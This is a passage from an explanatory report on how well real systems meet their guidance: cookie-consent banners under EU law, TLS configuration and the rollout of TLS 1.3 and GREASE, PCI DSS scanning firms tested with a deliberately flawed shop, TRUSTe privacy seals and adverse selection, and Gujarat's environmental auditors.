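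Tang and colleagues trace most ignored refusals to developers who had not properly connected the platform to their other scripts. On the website of *Scientific American*, for example, Google Analytics cookies still loaded after the researchers rejected that category of cookie. Undeclared cookies often come from content that the platform's scanner never triggered, such as an embedded video. Neither explanation requires bad faith, because a site owner could buy a well-known product, see a correct banner appear and believe that nothing more was needed.

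Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, looked for newer dark patterns, meaning designs that steer people towards a choice that benefits the site. Their tool, UMBRA, visited 14,000 sites during 2025, but it found banners on far fewer. In the EU sample it found 838, with these results:

- 61% made refusing take more clicks than accepting
- 45% set third-party cookies before the visitor did anything
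- 43% offered no way to withdraw consent that the tool could find
- 23% still had cookies in place after a refusal
- 9% asked visitors to pay if they refused

Some of UMBRA's other results need careful interpretation. It classed withdrawal as hard on 275 EU sites and reports this as 57%, which is correct only as a share of the 480 sites that had a way to withdraw. Withdrawal can also be classed as hard just because a site's banner doesn't mention the right to withdraw. The tool flagged 99% of banners for not defining cookies, though the researchers concede that the law doesn't always require a definition.

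UMBRA also reported no banners that lacked a reject option or hid it on a second page. Singh and colleagues credit regulators' fines for the disappearance of accept-only banners, but a fault in the detector seems more likely. If refusing took more clicks than accepting on 61% of sites, the reject option must have been missing or further away on those sites.

### Why the rates are so far apart

| Study | Sites in the rate | What it measures | Result |
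|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | 680 popular UK sites using five large platforms, 2019 | Positive act, equally easy refusal and no pre-ticked boxes | 11.8% pass |
| Dimova and colleagues | 2,479 European sites that had a banner throughout | A reject option on any layer | 2.94% pass in 2018, 30.66% in 2024 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1,312 popular sites using OneTrust or Cookiebot, 2024 | At least one undeclared, refused or contradictory cookie | 96–98% fail |
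| Singh and colleagues | 838 EU sites with a banner, 2025 | Cookies still present after a refusal | 23% fail |

The first two rates describe what a banner offers, and the other two what a site does afterwards. A newspaper with a clear "reject all" button on its first page, no pre-ticked boxes and one undeclared cookie from an embedded video would pass both design tests but fail ConsentChk. So it's a mistake to read 11.8%, 30.66% and the roughly 4% of sites without violations as one trend.

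The choice of sites matters as much. In 2019 about half of the UK sites studied by Nouwens and colleagues had a "reject all" button somewhere, far above the 2.94% that Dimova and colleagues found across Europe a year earlier. Popular sites with a commercial platform are probably more likely to have the button, and the two detection tools also differ. The gap between 23% and 86% for ignored refusals may have similar causes. ConsentChk visited each site ten times, opened further pages and compared every cookie with the site's own list, so it had many more chances to detect an ignored refusal.

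### Should regulators target platforms or site owners?

Nouwens and colleagues proposed that regulators require platforms to offer only compliant designs. The five platforms they studied held about 58% of the UK market, so correcting five products could in principle correct thousands of banners. The platforms' setup tools still let customers choose implied consent for European visitors, although EU law doesn't recognise it.

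Dimova and colleagues found evidence that improvements in cookie banners came from site owners, rather than from platforms responding to pressure from regulators, as they had expected. Reject options became more common at similar times on sites with and without a platform. Among sites that used one, neither new nor existing customers switched to compliant banners all at once, as they would have if a supplier had changed its product for everyone. In 2024, 55% of sites using Cookiebot and 49% of those using OneTrust showed a reject option, compared with 27% of sites with their own banner and 13% of those using a free tool called Cookies Consent.

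A campaign by the privacy group noyb fits this account. In May 2021 it sent complaints to 500 sites that used OneTrust, and by August 42% of them had fixed problems. noyb later filed 422 formal complaints, so many of the fixes were probably partial. The share of OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. The site owners are more likely than OneTrust to have caused this increase, since noyb had written to them.

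The study doesn't refute the proposal to regulate platforms, because it can't show how they would respond to a rule that bound them directly. Regulators have mostly acted against site owners, so it isn't surprising that site owners are the ones who changed. Some evidence also suggests that platforms matter. Cookiebot's biggest improvement came between June 2020 and December 2021, before the general rise of 2022, though Cookiebot may simply have attracted more careful customers.

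Dimova and colleagues favour more oversight of platforms. They point out that platforms have a commercial reason to maximise consent, and that some sell "consent optimization" and tools for testing which banner design gets the most acceptances. But a rule about banner designs would not be enough. Even if it put a reject button on every customer's site, the button would still fail wherever a developer had left a script unlabelled.

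### What enforcement has changed

Before the GDPR, a four-year study by Trevisan and colleagues found that 49% of sites set cookies before receiving consent and that the share breaking the ePrivacy rules stayed constant (reported in Nouwens et al.). With little enforcement, the legal duty was not enough to make these sites comply.

Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries to see whether regulators make a difference. Reject options were more common where regulators had handled more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42) and where they had published guidance on banners (0.62). Squaring these correlations shows that the number of cases could account for about 18% of the variation between countries, and published guidance for about 38%.

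| Country | Cookie cases | Guidance published | Banners with a reject option, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | 2020 | 61% |
| Spain | 74 | 2019, 2020, 2023 | 43% |
| Slovakia | None found | None found | 43% |
| France | 43 | 2020 | 42% |
| Belgium | 34 | 2023 | 31% |
| Lithuania | None found | None found | 14% |

We would expect these correlations if enforcement works, but they don't show that it does. A country whose people care about privacy may have both a busier regulator and more careful website owners. With only 23 countries, one or two unusual ones could shift the result considerably, and the link with the number of cases is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Guidance that Belgium published in 2023 can't explain what Belgian sites did in 2019. Slovakia did well without any recorded activity, perhaps because its sites followed changes elsewhere in Europe.

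The timing of changes in compliance gives better evidence. On 31 December 2021 the French regulator, CNIL, penalised Google and Meta for not offering a reject button alongside the accept button. Dimova and colleagues report that 16% more French sites were compliant by March 2022, and a further 22% by September. They found no similar increase after CNIL published its recommendation on cookies in 2020, or when the grace period for following it ended in March 2021. Penalties therefore seem to have increased compliance in France where guidance alone did not, even though guidance correlates more strongly with compliance across countries. The French evidence is weaker because reject buttons also spread elsewhere in Europe in 2022, and Google changed its banner across the EU that year. One of the study's authors also works for CNIL.

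Comparing the same site from different places also controls for the site's owner and budget. Tang and colleagues found about three times as many third-party cookies per site when visiting from Michigan, which has no comparable privacy law, as from Ireland. The law is a plausible reason, but American visitors may also be worth more to advertisers. The violation rate was above 96% in both places, so European visitors received far fewer cookies but were not much more likely to find a site that fully respected their choice.

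Regulators also contradict each other. The French authority says refusing must be as easy as accepting, while under Italian guidance a visitor's first action must be aimed at giving consent, never at refusing it. A company that uses one banner for all of Europe may be unable to satisfy both.

### Plans to change the rules

The European Commission has proposed moving part of the choice from the banner to software such as the browser. Article 88b of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would give the software's consent signal legal force, which the earlier Do Not Track signal lacked. A visitor could then decide once instead of on every site. Dimova and colleagues support the idea because a standard signal would leave less room for manipulative banners.

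The member states are less keen. In June 2026, Dachwitz (*Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten*, 2026) reported that the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, intended to delete the article after intensive lobbying. The Council agreed its position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Its text puts no duty on browsers (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). It would make sites wait four months after a refusal before asking again, and would exempt some advertising cookies from consent, including those that measure advertisements chosen to suit the page (Rijo, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, 2026). According to Rudl (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), the governments want to reduce the number of cookie banners, but only to a point.

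None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate a common text with the Council.

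## Why did web encryption come closer to its guidance, and where does it still depart from it?

A website makes no money from weak encryption, so its owner has less reason to ignore the guidance than the owner of a site that depends on tracking. Transport Layer Security (TLS) is the protocol that protects traffic between a browser and a website. *Coming of Age* (Kotzias, Razaghpanah and colleagues, 2018) reports that 90% of monitored connections in 2012 used TLS 1.0, a version from 1999. By 2018, 90% used TLS 1.2, then the newest finished version.

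### How a browser and a server agree on encryption

TLS stops others on the network from reading or altering what passes between browser and server, and it lets the browser check that it has reached the right server. The two sides first have to agree on how to encrypt, in an exchange called the handshake:

1. The browser lists the TLS versions, cipher suites and groups it supports. A cipher suite is a set of algorithms for encrypting and checking data. A group is the mathematical setting in which the two sides work out a shared secret key.
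2. The server picks from the list and replies with its choices.
3. The two sides work out the key, the browser checks the server's certificate, and encrypted traffic begins.

The protocol defines how each option works but lets the server's operator choose which to enable. In early 2020, operators could choose from over 360 ciphers and 44 elliptic curves (Simoiu, Nguyen and Durumeric, 2021, *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security*). Some choices are much weaker than others. For example, a server could comply with TLS 1.2 and still lack forward secrecy, which keeps old recordings of traffic unreadable if someone later steals the server's private key.

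Supporting weak encryption is a risk even if browsers normally choose a stronger option. In the 1990s, American export law limited the strength of encryption, so TLS included deliberately weak ciphers. When researchers disclosed the FREAK attack in 2015, 10% of popular websites still supported these ciphers. If a visitor's browser had a particular bug, an attacker who could interfere with the handshake could force the connection to use encryption that is easy to break.

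### Setting up a server by hand

Krombholz, Mayer and colleagues watched 28 students set up encryption on a web server in December 2015 (*I Have No Idea What I'm Doing*, 2017). The students had taken security courses and done well on a qualifying quiz, and 17 had worked as system administrators. Each had two hours to make a server running Apache, the most common web server software, secure enough to pass an audit.

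Four of them never got a valid configuration working. Of the other 24, six earned a grade in the A range on a widely used test, 16 got a B and two got a C. All 16 servers with a B failed to send the full chain of certificates linking the server's own certificate to a trusted authority, which capped the grade at B however strong the encryption was.

How the students made decisions is more worrying. They visited an average of 60 websites each, and those who reached the choice of cipher suites copied a recommendation from the web without questioning it, so the server's security depended on which page they happened to find. Twelve students said weak default settings were a serious problem.

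Krombholz and colleagues also interviewed seven security auditors, because students working for two hours on an unfamiliar machine may do worse than a professional with a week. The auditors often found weak configurations at real companies too. Administrators usually blamed the need to support old browsers, though several auditors thought this was often an excuse. All seven wanted server software to come with secure settings on by default. Stanek (2017), in *Secure by default*, tested the default TLS settings of a dozen servers and found that they were rarely secure.

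### Where secure settings came from

Simoiu and colleagues tested 678,000 popular websites in September 2019 and graded their encryption settings. Nearly 90% got an A or a B, which the researchers counted as secure, and nearly 40% got an A. About half of the A grades came from a handful of Cloudflare configurations. Cloudflare's servers sit between its customers' websites and their visitors, so customers get its encryption settings without having to understand them.

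Sites with a configuration that no other site shared did much worse, with 57% insecure. The study's best-known conclusion, that individually configured servers are more often insecure than not, is based on this figure. But the researchers found only about 7,700 different configurations, so at most about 1% of the sites can have had a unique one. This small group may include abandoned servers and some that must support very old devices. Cloudflare served roughly 133,000 of the sites, and nearly all of those received an A. Among the remaining sites, only about one in seven was insecure.

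The advantage of using a provider doesn't depend on that small group. After allowing for a site's popularity and domain ending, the odds of an A were 1.77 times as high for a site on Amazon's CloudFront service as for one on Apache.

Simoiu and colleagues also looked for the source of the weak settings. They examined the defaults of two web servers, Apache and Nginx, on Ubuntu, a common operating system. None earned an A, though the newest earned a B. Of the configuration guides they found through web searches, only 7.3% would have produced an A, and recent guides were no more secure than old ones. The defaults and guides are plausible causes of insecurity, but only 1.7% of sites used an Ubuntu default unchanged and under 1% matched a guide exactly. Most operators had changed something, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

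Simoiu and colleagues conclude that operators are moving to platforms that configure encryption for them, rather than getting better at configuring it themselves. A single scan can't show a change over time, but the spread of TLS 1.3 fits this explanation.

### How a few companies spread TLS 1.3

TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in August 2018, made forward secrecy mandatory and removed many of the old options. It has seven cipher suites, compared with more than a hundred for TLS 1.2, according to *Thou Shall Not Pass* (2026). Some earlier advice became part of the protocol, which left operators fewer ways to make a mistake. A server that also accepts TLS 1.2 still needs careful TLS 1.2 settings.

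The IETF finished TLS 1.2 in 2008, but hardly anyone used it until 2013, when attacks on older encryption methods gave operators a reason to move. TLS 1.3 reached about 20% of connections within 15 months, although no serious attack on TLS 1.2 was forcing the change. *Tracking the deployment of TLS 1.3 on the Web* (Holz, Hiller and colleagues, 2020) attributes the faster uptake to a few very large companies.

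In May 2019, Cloudflare accounted for 59.8% of the sites with TLS 1.3 among the million most popular. Google received 50% of the TLS 1.3 connections observed on research networks in North America, and Facebook received another 27%, though these shares may differ elsewhere. Google also makes a browser and Facebook makes its own apps, so each could upgrade both ends of a connection together. TLS 1.3 also needs one fewer round trip than the previous version before data can flow, which gave these companies a commercial reason to adopt it.

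Not every large provider adopted TLS 1.3 quickly. By late 2019, Amazon and Microsoft's Azure had enabled it on only a few percent of the popular sites they hosted, and the hosting company GoDaddy on practically none. At Squarespace, which builds and hosts websites for its customers, support rose from zero to nearly 90% of sites between February and March 2019. The company must have made the change for its customers, since thousands of site owners would not all have made it in the same month.

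Government sites had the lowest adoption of any common category, and financial and educational sites were also slow. Holz and colleagues suggest that such organisations are more driven by compliance, which may delay upgrades. They did not test this, and old equipment or tight budgets could have the same effect. If they are right, requiring organisations to use approved settings may keep them on older ones.

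### Connections that are ahead of the guidelines

Cybersecurity agencies publish guidelines on which TLS options administrators should allow. *Thou Shall Not Pass* compares four of these guidelines, from Italy, France, Germany and the United States, with real traffic. The traffic consists of 50.7 million handshakes between people at an Italian research institute, Fondazione Bruno Kessler, and outside servers, recorded over two weeks in October 2025. The comparison covers the TLS version, cipher suite and group that the server chose in each handshake.

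About 81% of the connections used TLS 1.3 and nearly all the rest used TLS 1.2. The obsolete TLS 1.0 appeared 5,592 times, or about once in 9,000 connections, and TLS 1.1 only 20 times. These figures come from one institution and give most weight to the servers its staff use most, so they barely reflect neglected websites. They also show only what each server chose for that connection, and the same server may still accept something weaker from another visitor.

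About 14% of the same connections failed the French guideline, and 80% failed the American one, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes. The difference can't come from the servers, because the traffic was identical.

Much of the failure came from new encryption methods. About 6.8 million connections (13.5%) used X25519MLKEM768, which combines a conventional way of agreeing on a key with one designed to resist quantum computers. No existing quantum computer can break today's encryption, but an attacker could record traffic now and decrypt it when one can. None of the four guidelines mentions this combination, so the study counted all these connections as non-compliant. They would account for nearly all the French failures. NIST standardised the quantum-resistant half of the combination in 2024, but its TLS guideline dates from 2019.

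The main cause of failure under the American and German guidelines was Curve25519, a group that all major browsers support and that has no publicly known weakness. The guidelines don't explain why they leave it out.

The 80% also depends partly on interpretation. The study treats TLS 1.2 as non-compliant under the American guideline, but the guideline calls for public-facing servers to support it, in a passage that Germenia, Manfredi and colleagues quote in *Automating Compliance for Improving TLS Security Postures*. If every TLS 1.2 connection counted as compliant, the failure rate would still be about 61%.

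### Two government websites out of 56

For a paper published in 2024, Germenia and colleagues had tested 56 ministry and government department websites in the same four countries, each against its own country's guideline. Only two complied fully. Another 12 met all the absolute requirements but used something their guideline advised against, and 42 broke at least one absolute requirement.

Like the all-or-nothing rule in WCAG, this method fails a site for a single fault, and many of the faults have little to do with security. Fourteen of the 15 American sites failed because they offered ChaCha20-Poly1305, a modern cipher with no known weakness. NIST's guideline forbids any cipher suite it doesn't list, and it doesn't list this one. Simoiu and colleagues, by contrast, took a recommendation of ChaCha ciphers as a sign that a configuration guide was up to date.

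Other sites stopped complying because they kept their old settings after the rules changed. The German guideline had recommended certain 2048-bit keys but prohibited one type from January 2023 and another from January 2024. The agency did not reissue the document when those dates arrived, which may be why administrators missed the change. Default settings probably caused further failures, since OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, enables signature algorithms that the French and American guidelines prohibit.

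Italian sites had fewer problems, mainly because the Italian guideline requires less. Many would have failed the American guideline because of the same default settings. The figure of two in 56 therefore can't show which government has the most secure websites, or even that most of the sites are insecure.

### When following the guidance is less safe

Counting every departure from a guideline puts very different cases together:

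| What the server used | Why it counts as a departure | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|
| X25519MLKEM768 | None of the four guidelines mentions it | Adds protection against future quantum computers |
| Curve25519 | NIST has not approved it | No known weakness |
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | NIST's guideline does not list it | No known weakness |
| Facebook's own TLS 1.3 variant | It is not a standardised version | Probably little, since the draft behind it matches the final protocol |
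| TLS 1.0 | Agencies advise against it or prohibit it | Open to known attacks |
| RC4, an old cipher | None of the four guidelines approves it | Attackers can recover some of the encrypted data |

An administrator who switched off X25519MLKEM768 to satisfy a guideline would make visitors' traffic easier to decrypt later. But an option isn't safe just because it is new or unlisted. The study also found a few hundred connections using RC4, some of which did not check the server's identity. A rule against anything unlisted prohibits these along with the post-quantum connections, and an agency can reasonably want time to examine a method before approving it.

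Advice that was sensible when written can also become dangerous. After researchers published the BEAST attack in 2011, the usual advice was to use RC4 for older connections, because the attack didn't affect it. From March 2013, researchers published increasingly strong attacks on RC4 itself. Kotzias and colleagues found that its use took several years to fall substantially. In 2019, 40% of the sites that Simoiu and colleagues marked down to a C still supported it. Some of those sites' operators may have followed what was then good advice and never looked at the settings again.

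Automatic enforcement makes an outdated list more harmful. *Thou Shall Not Pass* presents TLSGatekeeper, a tool that can block connections on an organisation's network if they break a chosen policy. In a demonstration enforcing the American guideline, it blocked connections because they used Curve25519. The same policy would have blocked about 80% of connections in the institute's own traffic. Administrators can write their own policy instead, but someone then has to keep it up to date.

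### Servers that broke when something new arrived

Network equipment that rejected unfamiliar messages had already delayed TLS 1.3. TLS was designed to let new versions work alongside old ones. If a browser offers a version that a server doesn't support, the server should choose an older one that both support. Some servers instead dropped the connection, a fault called version intolerance. *TLS version intolerance* (Taubert, 2016) lists load balancers, routers and firewalls among the other products with faulty TLS software.

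A developer could easily miss the fault. If no browser offers anything newer than TLS 1.2, a server that wrongly rejects newer versions still works for every visitor, so the developer tests it against existing browsers, finds no problem and ships it. In the terms used earlier for websites, the server passes the test without meeting the requirement. Security Boulevard's *You Can Now Help Identify Middleboxes Holding Back TLS 1.3 Adoption* (2017) explains that after some years, developers may treat a part of the protocol that was meant to change as if it were fixed, which engineers call ossification.

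Browser makers had dealt with this before by retrying failed connections with an older version. That kept faulty servers working, but it also let an attacker force the browser to use weaker encryption by causing a failure on purpose. The POODLE attack of 2014 exploited browsers' fallback to SSL 3, a 1996 predecessor of TLS.

Cloudflare supported TLS 1.3 by default from 2016, but more than a year later the major browsers still did not (Sullivan, *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*). *The Era of TLS 1.3* (Holz, Amann and colleagues, 2019) reports that Firefox and Chrome had started trials and then suspended them because of incompatible network devices, including some from the security company Blue Coat.

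The protocol's designers eventually disguised TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2. A TLS 1.3 browser identifies its version as 1.2 and puts the real version number in an extension, an optional field that older servers should ignore. The designers also filled an obsolete field with a meaningless value so that the handshake looks like it is resuming an earlier connection. Browsers could then switch TLS 1.3 on, and Cloudflare reported that the new version's share of connections to sites on its network rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to 5–6% by May 2018. The faulty devices stayed in place, and the standard now permanently includes a workaround for products that broke its rules.

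### Sending meaningless values on purpose

GREASE is a way to expose such faults before they spread. Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, compares an unused part of a protocol to a joint that rusts shut unless it is kept moving. GREASE reserves a set of hexadecimal values, such as 0A0A and 1A1A, that will never mean anything. A browser picks some at random and adds them to its lists of versions, cipher suites, groups and extensions.

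A correct server ignores the unknown values that GREASE adds and chooses an option it recognizes. A faulty one rejects the connection, so its developer is likely to notice the first time anyone tests it with an ordinary browser. TLS already required servers to ignore unknown values, so GREASE adds no new requirement, but it makes violations an immediate problem for whoever made the mistake.

Several details stop people from getting round it:

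- Servers must not treat the reserved values differently from any other unknown value.
- Browsers should not try again without GREASE after a failure, since that would hide the fault.
- Browsers should vary the values but may keep their positions fixed for a whole software release, so that a faulty server fails every time and an automatic retry can't mask the problem.

Adopting GREASE is optional. Benjamin's document is informational, and under it browsers MAY send the GREASE values. Google's Chrome does send them, and developers who break compatibility with Chrome will soon find out. Holz, Hiller and colleagues found the values in 56.7% of the connections they monitored.

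GREASE can only reveal devices that mishandle unknown values in these lists, and a developer could program a server to ignore only the reserved values, despite the rule against it. High use of GREASE doesn't prove that it works. The quick spread of post-quantum groups is encouraging, because a new group arrives through one of the lists that GREASE exercises, but no study cited here compares that spread with what would have happened without GREASE. Internet engineers have come to accept the underlying principle. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) examines how regular use of the mechanisms for changing a protocol helps keep them usable.

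## What does a certificate prove?

Browser makers can expose a faulty server by connecting to it. Most customers can't test the businesses they deal with in this way, so they rely on a certificate from an outside assessor. A few researchers have tested the assessors, by giving them known faults to find or by repeating their measurements a few days later.

Studies have found many wrong certificates, for several reasons. The assessor's test may be too weak to find a fault. A firm may choose and pay its own assessor. Firms with something to hide may be the most eager to apply. And a firm may stop following the standard after the assessor leaves.

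### A shop with 35 deliberate flaws

Businesses that take card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which Visa, Mastercard and other card companies maintain through a joint council. Its 12 main requirements range from network security to staff policies. A merchant's bank asks for proof of compliance. All merchants fill in a questionnaire about themselves and have an outside firm scan their systems over the internet every quarter. Only the largest, with more than six million transactions a year, must always have an on-site audit, so the scan is the only outside check on most online shops.

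PCI DSS-compliant merchants have still had data stolen. In 2013, thieves took the details of 40 million cards from the American retailer Target, which was considered compliant at the time.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scanning firms with a working online shop called BuggyCart, which had 35 security flaws they could switch on and off. A remote scan could in principle find 29 of these, and under the council's rules a merchant must fix 26 of the 29 before getting a certificate. The other six concerned how the shop stored passwords and card details, which nobody can see from outside. For each scanning firm, the researchers did the following:

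1. They switched on all the flaws and ordered a scan.
2. They fixed only what the firm told them to fix.
3. They ordered another scan to get the certificate.
4. They counted the flaws that were still in the certified shop.

They completed the test with six firms, only four of which were on the council's approved list. Two of those four shared a scanning system, so the results cover five systems.

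| Scanning service | Price | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | $2,995 and $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

All six firms certified a shop with serious flaws. Price was a poor guide to quality, since the $250 service left fewer flaws in place than the $2,995 one. (The researchers withheld the firms' names because some of the contracts forbid customers to publish test results.)

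Some of the flaws remained because the scanners missed them. None detected that the shop's login and registration forms sent customers' details over an unencrypted connection. None found the two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login box, a common attack called SQL injection. Such flaws are hard to find from outside, which partly explains why the scanners missed them despite each sending the shop between 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Four general website scanners, which the researchers ran for comparison, found only two of the seven flaws they should have caught.

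That excuse doesn't cover the flaws that scanners found but let pass. All six firms noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which is an automatic failure under the council's guideline. Only two insisted on a fix, while the other four listed it as a minor or informational point and issued the certificate.

The scanners could also be too strict. Scanner 2 wrongly flagged the shop's currency menu as a SQL injection flaw, and the researchers had to rewrite harmless code to pass.

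Rahaman and colleagues chose the four approved firms from a list of 97, looking for ones that seemed reputable and that they could afford. They added the two unapproved firms because some website owners use such services. The results may therefore not be typical of the industry. But the approved firms had all passed the council's test, which requires them to scan a site with known flaws. The council told the researchers that it keeps changing this site to stop firms from learning the answers. Passing that test evidently did not guarantee a thorough scan of a site the firms had never seen.

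### What the scan of 1,203 live sites shows

The researchers then examined 1,203 real websites that take card payments. They couldn't attack sites that were open for business, so they checked only the 17 flaws they could test for harmlessly. They found at least one flaw on 94% of the sites, and 86% had at least one that should have prevented certification.

The researchers didn't check which sites had certificates, so this figure can't be read as the share of certified shops that don't deserve them. They assumed that most sites had passed a scan because banks require one. They also suggest that some banks may not be enforcing that requirement, which could explain the result.

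A single flaw also accounts for much of the 86%. Pages on 63% of the sites loaded scripts from other companies without checking them for tampering. Only one of the five scanning systems had detected this flaw in BuggyCart, so a site could easily have it and still pass. Flaws that an attacker could exploit more directly were rarer: 14% of sites let visitors use an unencrypted connection, 9% ran outdated remote-access software with known weaknesses, and 5% left a database open to the internet.

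### Why the mix of applicants matters

The number of wrong certificates depends on both who applies and how good the assessor is. Suppose 100 firms apply and 30 are deficient. The assessor catches 60% of the deficient firms and passes every sound one. It rejects 18 firms and certifies 82, of which 12 are deficient, so about 15% of the certificates are wrong.

Now suppose 50 of the 100 applicants are deficient. The same assessor, working just as carefully, rejects 30 and certifies 70, of which 20 are deficient. The share of wrong certificates almost doubles to 29%.

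In both cases the certified firms are better than the applicants as a whole. But a customer usually chooses between a certified firm and an uncertified one, and most uncertified firms never applied. Suppose 900 firms never applied and 180 of them (20%) are deficient.

| | 30 of 100 applicants deficient | 50 of 100 applicants deficient |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient applicants rejected | 18 | 30 |
| Deficient applicants certified | 12 | 20 |
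| Sound applicants certified | 70 | 50 |
| Deficient share of certified firms | 12 of 82 (15%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |
| Deficient share of uncertified firms | 198 of 918 (22%) | 210 of 930 (23%) |

The certificate helps the customer when the assessor sees the first group of applicants, but with the second group the customer would do better to choose an uncertified firm, even though the assessor has rejected most of the deficient applicants and passed every sound one.

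Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the general condition from Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence. Let *t* mean that a firm is trustworthy and *s* that it has a seal. Seeing the seal should raise a customer's confidence only if

P(*s* | *t*) > P(*s* | not *t*)

In words, trustworthy firms must be more likely to have the seal than untrustworthy ones. The second group in the table fails this condition because 50 of its 770 sound firms are certified (6.5%), compared with 20 of its 230 deficient ones (8.7%).

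Certification can suffer from adverse selection, the problem insurers face when bad drivers are the keenest to buy cover. A seal is attractive to a firm that customers would otherwise distrust, while a well-known firm may gain little from one. If the seal is easy to get, untrustworthy firms will apply in large numbers.

Nobody would pay for the seal if all customers stopped trusting it, but Edelman suggests that it can survive if some are naive or slow to learn. The worse firms that join later then benefit from the reputation that early, reputable members gave it.

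### Were TRUSTe's members less trustworthy?

TRUSTe sold privacy seals to websites, including Microsoft's and eBay's. Edelman checked whether sites with the seal deserved it, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor entered a different email address in each site's sign-up form and counted the junk mail that arrived. It also installed each site's programs on a separate virtual computer and looked for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

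Among roughly half a million popular sites, SiteAdvisor's tests marked 5.4% of TRUSTe members (50 of 924) as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without the seal. The difference remained after Edelman controlled for popularity and domain ending. It shrank but was still statistically significant when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

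The 5.4% depends on which members Edelman counted, however. In his historical figures, 3.4% of all 1,554 members listed in January 2006 were untrustworthy, much closer to the 2.5% for other sites. The figures are also consistent with worse firms joining later. None of the 28 members in January 1998 had a bad rating, and 1.8% of members did by January 2000. Edelman had no ratings from those years, so he applied recent ones to the old membership lists and assumed that sites had not changed much.

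TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion when an early version of the study appeared. It said that 12% of applicants failed to get the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. Those changes suggest that the process did some good, even if the members were still worse than average afterwards. The rejection rate doesn't tell us much by itself, because an assessor that rejects 12 firms out of 100 has done well if 13 were deficient and badly if 40 were.

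TRUSTe also disputed the four bad examples that Edelman had named. Two were no longer members. A third had never been certified, but a database error at TRUSTe had put it on the public list, so Edelman's membership data contained at least one mistake. The fourth was still a member and, according to TRUSTe, would have to submit its software to a new certification programme.

The company's best argument was that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy. TRUSTe's rules at the time set no limit on how many emails a member could send and did not cover the software it offered for download. A site could therefore deserve its certificate by following every rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Edelman replies that ordinary users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Both can be right, because a seal that correctly showed a site met TRUSTe's requirements may still have misled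 visitors about what most of them wanted to know.

In another study, the assessor hadn't checked a statement about privacy. Leon and colleagues found faulty P3P cookie codes on 134 TRUSTe-certified sites, slightly over a third of the certified sites. The error rate was about the same among sites in general. TRUSTe's president, Fran Maier, explained that the company had members attest that their P3P statements matched their privacy policies, according to *TRUSTe’s response to CMU’s findings*. A visitor who saw the seal couldn't tell that TRUSTe had taken the member's word for this part.

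Stricter entry requirements might keep worse firms out. A competing seal, BBBOnLine Privacy, evaluated its applicants in more detail, and only three of the 287 members in Edelman's sample (1%) had a bad rating. But three sites are too few to show much, and the difference from other sites was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was that members were more likely to have a bad rating. The detailed evaluation was also slow and expensive. BBBOnLine built up a backlog of applicants, had issued only 631 certificates, and eventually closed the programme to new applicants.

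### When the firm pays its own auditor

TRUSTe earned a fee only when it certified a site, and the scanning firms in the PCI DSS study also depend on the merchants they assess. This dependence may make assessors lenient, but neither study can separate its effect from that of weak tests or a bad mix of applicants. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat could isolate the effect because the researchers changed who hired and paid the auditors.

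Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and sent a report to the factory and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the state regulator.

The scheme's rules included safeguards. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and a new licence every two years, could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and could lose their licence for inaccurate reports. No audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years running. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

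Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. The trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for new rules and left the rest under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

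- **Assignment:** the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- **Rechecks:** engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonus:** in the second year, the most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

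Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. This showed how accurate ordinary audits had been.

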